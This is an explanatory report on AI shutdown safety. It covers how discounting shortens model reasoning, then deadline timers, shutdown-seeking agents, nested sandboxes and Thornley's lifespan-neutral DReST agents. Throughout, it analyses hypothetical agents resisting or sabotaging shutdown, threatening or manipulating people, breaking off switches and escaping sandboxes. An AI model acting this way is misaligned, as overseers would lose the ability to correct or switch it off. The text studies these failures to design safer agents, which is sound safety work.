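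Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems with and without discounting. With discounting, a correct answer earned γ^K instead of 1, where K was the number of reasoning tokens. They didn't discount for tokens in the final answer, and they didn't discount a separate reward for formatting it correctly.

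If γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy provably has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, takes the fewest steps to reach a correct answer. A lower γ can favour a quicker but less accurate policy. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 95% of the time and takes 300 tokens, and another is right 90% of the time and takes 100. The quicker one earns more if 0.90 is greater than 0.95γ^200, which is true when γ is below about 0.9997 (a half-life shorter than about 2,600 tokens). In this example, discounting can reduce accuracy even when the half-life is more than eight times the length of the slower answer.

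In the main experiments, discounting shortened the answers considerably. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Mean length, undiscounted | Mean length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 tokens | 109 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 tokens | 385 tokens |
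| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 tokens | 708 tokens |

The losses in accuracy were small partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They considered only settings that matched or beat the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers. When they varied γ for another small model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also make them less accurate.

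Ayoub and colleagues also warn that if training changes a model too fast, it can collapse, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. To prevent this, they penalised the model for moving far from a recent version of itself. When they discounted the whole answer instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

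Too much discounting can change how a model reasons as well as how long it takes. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), setting γ too low for the correctness reward reduced performance. The model also switched approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that didn't seem to lead straight to a correct answer. A low γ worked better for a penalty on repetition, because it linked the penalty more closely to the tokens that caused it. The researchers therefore gave each type of reward its own discount factor.

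Designers can also vary the pressure to be brief over the course of training. *Not All Tokens Matter* argues for rewarding longer reasoning at first, so that the model discovers more ways to solve problems, and penalising length only once its performance has levelled off. It would be hard to say which discount rate, if any, a model trained this way had learned.

The experiments by Ayoub and colleagues support the claim that discounting makes a model finish sooner, at least for maths answers. They measured accuracy and length, not whether discounting makes a model prefer being switched off. When a model produces the token that ends its answer, it receives its reward for that answer, but the system running it can go on to the next question. The models had no way to switch themselves off, and they weren't asked to choose between rewards at different dates.

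Short answers also don't prove that a model has become impatient. Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty per token is equivalent to discounting in their setting. But the two differ over shutdown, because only the penalty gives an agent with nothing left to gain a reason to accept a small loss of reward in order to be off. To tell them apart, an experimenter could train some copies of a model with discounting and others with a token penalty, adjusting both until the answers were equally long. Each copy could then choose between idling and accepting a small loss of reward to switch itself off. The experimenter could also interrupt each copy partway through a list of problems, as in the shutdown experiments described earlier, and see whether the copies trained with a lower γ resisted less when more problems remained.

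## Would a deadline, a shutdown goal or indifference to lifespan work better?

Discounting affects how an agent treats its off switch only indirectly, by shrinking the rewards it would collect later. Designers could instead build shutdown into the agent's preferences. They might give it a deadline by which it should be off, make being off its only goal, or train it to have no preference about how long it runs. None of these designs needs discounting, but adding it changes how each one behaves, sometimes for the worse.

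### A deadline for being off

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a shutdown timer that David Dalrymple proposed in 2022. The agent works on its task for T steps. If it is still on at the end, it receives a penalty larger than all the reward it could have earned.

Suppose the task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step and being off gives 0, so the agent's total reward before any penalty is at most T. The designers set the penalty for being on at the deadline to CT, where C is greater than 1. If at least one plan is certain to switch the agent off in time, the agent's best plan does so with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

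The proof is short. An agent that has a chance q of still being on at the deadline can expect at most

T − qCT = T(1 − qC).

If q is greater than 1/C, this is below 0. The plan that is certain to switch the agent off earns at least 0, so it is better. For example, with 600 steps and C = 1,000, the penalty is 600,000 and the agent has at least a 99.9% chance of being off in time.

The deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has no button to guard. It also has no reason to tamper with its clock, because it judges tampering by its current goal, which penalizes running late. Engineers have to tell the agent the time, since an action that is right at the start may be wrong just before the deadline. The fixed date also makes the agent's plans time-consistent.

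A deadline limits long-term plans much more than discounting does. A discounting agent with a half-life of one week may still attempt a takeover that takes nearly two years. An agent with a one-week deadline that cares about nothing afterward gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than a week, however large the reward. Within that week, though, it doesn't prefer earlier reward to later reward.

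That patience can make it resist an early shutdown. Dalrymple's example is the laundry-folding robot mentioned earlier, which has ten minutes for the job. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But if it can protect itself from an early shutdown in two minutes, it may do so when it thinks the chance of one is above 20%. Protecting itself leaves eight minutes for folding. If it doesn't protect itself and a shutdown would come at the start, it has an average of 10(1 − p) minutes, where p is the chance of shutdown. That is less than eight when p is above 0.2. If the shutdown would come after five minutes, the robot has less to lose, and the threshold rises to 40%.

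Discounting makes the robot less defensive. With a half-life of one minute, the first two minutes of folding account for about three quarters of the job's value. The robot therefore gives up those two minutes to defend itself only if it estimates that the chance of losing all ten is above about 75%.

But discounting can also undermine the deadline. For a robot with γ = 0.9 per step, the penalty of 600,000 after 600 steps counts for only about 2 × 10^−22 at the start. This does no harm if the robot can always reach its off switch, because it will press the switch shortly before the deadline, when the penalty is close. But if it can gain 1 point at the start by doing something that permanently breaks the switch, it will, whereas a robot that didn't discount would leave the switch alone.

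#### Doubts about the clock and the switch

Some readers of the proposal asked what the agent would do if it wasn't sure of the time. If its rewards stopped at the deadline, it would carry on afterwards in case its clock was fast. The penalty makes it stop early instead. In the example with 600 steps, the robot can gain at most 600 by carrying on, so it switches itself off as soon as it sees more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the next step is the deadline. With an unreliable clock, it would therefore leave some laundry undone.

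Doubts about the off switch are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to the switch failing. With a penalty of 600,000 points, the expected loss is 60 points, so the robot would give up as much as one of its ten minutes to remove the risk. It might build a second machine to destroy it if the robot was still running after the deadline, and that machine might need to control the surroundings to be sure of succeeding.

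Dalrymple answered that if C is not too large, the robot wouldn't find it worthwhile to build anything so elaborate. With C = 10, the same doubt lowers its expected score by only 0.6 points, less than one step of work does. But the guarantee then falls from 99.9% to 90%, and, as a critic pointed out, a robot that has already folded the laundry loses nothing by using its remaining time to make small improvements to its chance of being off. Raising C therefore strengthens both the guarantee and the agent's reason to control what happens after its shutdown.

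Patient outsiders can also pay the agent to build a successor that has no deadline. Thornley and colleagues have a more basic worry, which is that any deadline long enough for the agent to be useful may be too long to be safe. People could run the agent for short periods and check its work before each restart, but this helps only if the agent doesn't care what happens in later periods. People also can't count on the agent to obey them before the time is up, so they would still need an off switch.

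### An agent that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make such an agent useful by preventing it from shutting itself down and offering to shut it down in return for work.

For example, the designers might lock the off-button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and open the safe once the agent has completed enough tasks. If the agent learns to hack before then, it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using its new skill against people. If the designers are more worried about internet access, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. The 2016 proposal for an agent that seeks its own death also used self-destruction as a tripwire, but here the designers try to choose which abilities trigger it.

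Goldstein and Robinson also expect this goal to prevent endless rechecking. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips can always count them again, but an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. It is also hard for an agent to believe wrongly that it is off, because it must be running to believe anything.

#### How discounting makes shutdown urgent

Suppose the agent gets a one-time reward of 1 point for shutting down. At the start, a shutdown at time τ is worth γ^τ, so an agent with γ below 1 maximizes this value by shutting down as soon as possible.

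This urgency is useful if the agent can already reach the button. A commenter on a draft of the proposal suggested that an agent seeking permanent shutdown might first disempower humanity, so that nobody could revive it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of revival, in which case the agent would lose its whole reward, and it could remove this risk by working for 1,000 steps. An agent with γ = 1 would do the work. An agent with γ = 0.99 would press the button at once, because immediate shutdown is worth 0.99 and shutdown after the work is worth about 0.00004. The agent would do the work only if its half-life were above about 69,000 steps.

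Goldstein and Robinson give another reason for the agent not to try to disempower humanity. The attempt could fail, and people might stop the agent from reaching its goal, so an ordinary attempt to shut down is more reliable. If people noticed what it was planning, they could also let it shut down.

Urgency is dangerous when people control the shutdown button. Suppose an agent can earn its shutdown by working honestly for 100 steps. It can instead threaten people, who may shut it down after five steps. If the threat fails, they never shut it down.

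| Discount factor γ | Value of honest work | Value of a threat that works | Chance of success needed to prefer the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never preferred |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.95 | above 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.59 | above 0.0045% |

An agent with γ = 0.9 would make a threat even if it had only one chance in 20,000 of working. It would have a similar reason to manipulate people, since persuading somebody to open the safe may be much quicker than doing the job. For this design, impatience considerably strengthens the original objection that the agent will misbehave to get itself shut down.

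#### Making misbehaviour slow

Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem with the agent's environment that people can correct. If an agent that should draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to provoke a shutdown, people shut it down and build a better version. People might also give a misbehaving agent a "slow shutdown", cutting its computing power to leave it on but able to do almost nothing. The agent then has to wait to be shut down and can't misbehave further in the meantime.

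In the example above, if the threat is sure to work, the slow shutdown has to last at least 95 steps to make honest work as good as threatening. This is true at every γ below 1, because the agent only compares how soon each route gets it shut down. For a job lasting a year, the slow shutdown would have to last nearly a year. People also have to recognise the misbehaviour, because an agent that tricks them into believing it has finished the job will get the quick shutdown.

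Training could also teach the agent a slightly different goal. An agent rewarded for pressing an off-button may come to care about pressing the button itself, and then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as the agent's computing use falling below a threshold. A critic of the draft doubted that this would be clear enough for modern systems, which may run as many copies at once and help to train new versions. It is unclear which copies or versions an agent would have to switch off to count as shut down.

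People may also be unable to change the goal later, because the agent may resist losing it. Developers could get around the manipulation problem by using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, and deploying agents with ordinary goals once the development process seems safe. But the deployed agents would then have no tripwire.

#### Two sandboxes

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* works out the tripwire in more detail. The agent's main goal is to be off, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it can't switch itself off. It starts inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability will get through it, and the off-button is in the space between them.

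The designers have to provide an exit for each danger. If they worry that the agent will manipulate people, they might let it out of the inner sandbox once it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. These puzzles have to be easier than manipulating someone. If they worry about internet access, they can set up a website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits.

Conitzer wants the shutdown to be quick and graceful. Discounting a single reward for being off is a simple way to make the agent hurry, but it doesn't ensure a graceful shutdown, because the quickest route may also be the most destructive.

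The agent could waste time looking for a way to get switched off. Suppose that being off is worth 1,000 to it and that useful work earns a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 100, so another step of searching is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 0.11%. The threshold is about the same at γ = 0.9. If each failed attempt lowers the chance of success, the agent soon gives up and starts work, as Conitzer expects. But if it ranks any chance of being off above any amount of work, it will keep searching as long as it sees any chance of success.

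He also sketches a proof that people using this design would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI with abilities between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

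Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them to show how much has to go right. The last seems especially doubtful. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off could strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI goes back to work, which would defeat the purpose. The design could also be dangerous if it works well for a long time, because people may come to depend on an AI and then suddenly lose it when it finds a way to switch itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

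### No preference about lifespan

An agent causes trouble if it would give up something it values either to be shut down or to stay on. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that would make neither sacrifice. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, such as ten steps with two cups of coffee to ten steps with one. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

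An agent with no preference between a short life and a long one chooses at random when it has to pick between them. This lack of preference is more robust than a tie between two equal rewards, which any increase in one reward would break. Thornley compares it to choosing ice cream, where someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. The agent's lack of preference is stronger still, because no improvement to a long life, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

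In the real world, such an agent can never be certain when it will shut down. Each action leaves every lifespan possible and only changes the probabilities, so the agent doesn't decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if a shop picks your free ice cream by spinning a wheel and you don't mind which flavour you get, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. He calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to shift probability between lifespans.

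His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more at the second. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two at the second.

| Choice | Total if it shuts down after one step | Total if it shuts down after two | Expected total |
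|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that is neutral about its lifespan compares resisting with allowing shutdown within each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both lifespans, so this agent allows it.

Discounting could produce the same choice here, but only if it is steep. An ordinary maximiser values allowing shutdown at 1 + 0.2γ and resisting at 1.8γ, so it allows shutdown if γ is below 0.625. If it could make 1,000 paperclips at the second step instead of two, γ would have to be below about 0.001. The neutral agent allows shutdown whatever γ is and however many paperclips it could make at the second step, because it makes one fewer paperclip in either lifespan if it resists. Designers therefore don't have to make it impatient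 for it to accept shutdown.

#### What γ still does

Thornley and colleagues note that designers can still use the discount factor γ in the usual way to make the agent prefer finishing a task sooner. If γ is below 1, the agent prefers a ten-step life in which it makes coffee after two steps to a ten-step life in which it makes coffee after nine. But it has no preference between either of these lives and one in which it makes coffee after two steps and shuts down after three.

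Neutrality alone doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar now, or wait and earn 3 dollars at the next step if it is still on. Taking the dollar is better if the agent shuts down before the next step, and waiting is better if it doesn't. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, a neutral agent adds up the value of each choice across the possible lifespans, ignoring how likely its own choice makes them. If both lifespans count equally, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3γ, so the agent waits if γ is above two thirds. A very impatient neutral agent therefore passes up good investments, like any other very impatient agent.

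Designers can choose how much weight the agent gives each possible lifespan. If they set the weights as though there were a fixed 1% chance of shutdown after each step, a reward t steps away counts 0.99^t as much as one now, as long as its size doesn't depend on when the agent shuts down. The agent then plans like one that discounts rewards with γ = 0.99. Unlike an ordinary agent facing a real 1% chance of shutdown at each step, it gains nothing by lowering that chance.

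#### Training an agent to vary its lifespan

The training method uses a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which lowers the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same lifespan. This discount does not depend on delay.

The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. If it picks up a coin worth c in game number i, its reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

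Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N counts how often the agent has already chosen its current lifespan, k is the number of lifespans on offer, and m is the most reward it could collect in a life of that length. Suppose there are two lifespans, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one in all its first four games. In the fifth game, a long life multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, and a short one multiplies it by 0.9^(−2), or about 1.23. If it had chosen each lifespan twice, either would multiply its reward by 1.

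The agent would benefit from alternating between lifespans, but it can't remember earlier games or tell which game it is in. Its best option is to choose its lifespan at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

They tested the method on simple agents that learned a separate rule for each situation in a grid. In their main example, a game lasted four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 games. Both groups discounted each coin by a factor γ of 0.95 per step of delay, and the DReST agents also had a λ of 0.9.

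| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Neutrality measures how random the choice of lifespan is, and its maximum here is 1, for an even split. The ordinary agents' score is about what an agent would get by pressing the button 97% of the time. Usefulness is the average share of coins an agent collected out of those it could have reached in the lifespan it chose. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, so training them to be neutral took little extra time.

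In a further test, with γ = 1, Thornley and colleagues didn't adjust the rewards for what each lifespan offered. One coin was always worth 1 and the other between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, but an agent can score 0.5 while picking the same lifespan 89% of the time. They suggest that a lower λ would keep the agent's choices more balanced when the rewards are very unequal.

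According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have since used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to train agents that also came close to the best possible neutrality and usefulness in grids. Together, the experiments show that DReST can teach simple agents to vary their lifespans at random, but not yet that such agents leave an off switch alone. In the 2024 experiments, the agent's choice fully determined its lifespan, and nobody tried to shut it down. The claim that agents that choose lifespans at random will also refuse to give anything up to survive longer still depends on Thornley's argument about competent agents. His team plans to test this claim with buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time.

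#### When neutrality isn't enough

Neutrality prevents resistance to shutdown only when resisting uses some of the agent's resources. Thornley expects deliberate resistance to take at least some time or energy in almost every case. But an agent might block shutdown without meaning to, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its off-button because that was the best site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

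A neutral agent can also have a reason to prepare resistance in advance. Suppose it will soon learn whether the last step of a longer life would bring three paperclips or none, with equal chances. People will probably shut it down before that step if the news is good, but will let it continue if the news is bad. So in the cases where it lives longer, the news was usually bad. If the agent builds a robot that will protect it only if the news is good, a longer life becomes more likely to include the three paperclips. In Thornley's example, this raises the expected total for that lifespan from 2.5 to about 3.3.

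The agent pays for the robot whichever lifespan it gets, so a high enough price deters it. Impatience does add some protection here, because the extra paperclips come two steps after the payment. If both lifespans count equally and the agent pays at the first step, it will pay up to about 0.42 paperclips at γ = 1, but only up to about 0.10 at γ = 0.5.

Neutral agents are also reckless about being shut down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. Stealing raises its chance of being shut down before the next step from 1% to 99%, and if it survives it will earn another 100 dollars. An ordinary maximiser with γ = 1 expects 100 dollars from honest work and 3 from stealing, so it works honestly. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it one dollar more whether its lifespan is short or long. Making it more patient doesn't help, because in the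 longer lifespan it earns the later 100 dollars either way.

Thornley replies that if a neutral agent steals, people can shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. He sees this as a major advantage, because designers get more than one chance to correct the agent's other goals. This reply works well for a theft that people can discover and put right, but it is much less reassuring if a reckless act does permanent damage before anyone can shut the agent down.

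The agent doesn't have to be careless about other dangers. If designers define shutdown as receiving a particular signal, being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. Thornley describes a robot that can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of surviving to do four steps of useful work, or wait one step and then do three steps for certain. On average, it would do two steps of work by crossing at once and three by waiting, so it waits. With a discount factor of γ per step, it would wait only if γ + γ² + γ³ were greater than 1, so it would cross at once if γ were below about 0.54.

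#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that people often have good reason to want an agent to run for longer. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only some of the time. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. A neutral agent that presses the button half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, against 100 for the ordinary agent. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score is based only on how its coins compare with the most it could have collected in each lifespan. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise this gap between the score and usefulness in the ordinary sense.

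He compares the neutral agent to somebody who argues against paying taxes. This person reasons that they will wish they had kept the money whether or not they go to jail, so they decide not to pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In answer to a similar comparison, Thornley points out that the person prefers staying out of trouble, while a neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life. The agent therefore makes no mistake by its own standards, but this doesn't help a user who wanted the other coins.

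How much the user loses depends on who decides when the agent stops. Outside these games, a neutral agent won't give up anything to raise its chance of finishing a valuable job before shutdown. If its users know that the job is valuable, they can leave the agent on and lose little. The loss is larger if they don't know, or if an automatic rule shuts the agent down when more careful work would have prevented it. Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is common and severe enough to justify this loss. If he is wrong, losing some coins may be a small loss in exchange for an agent that people can switch off.
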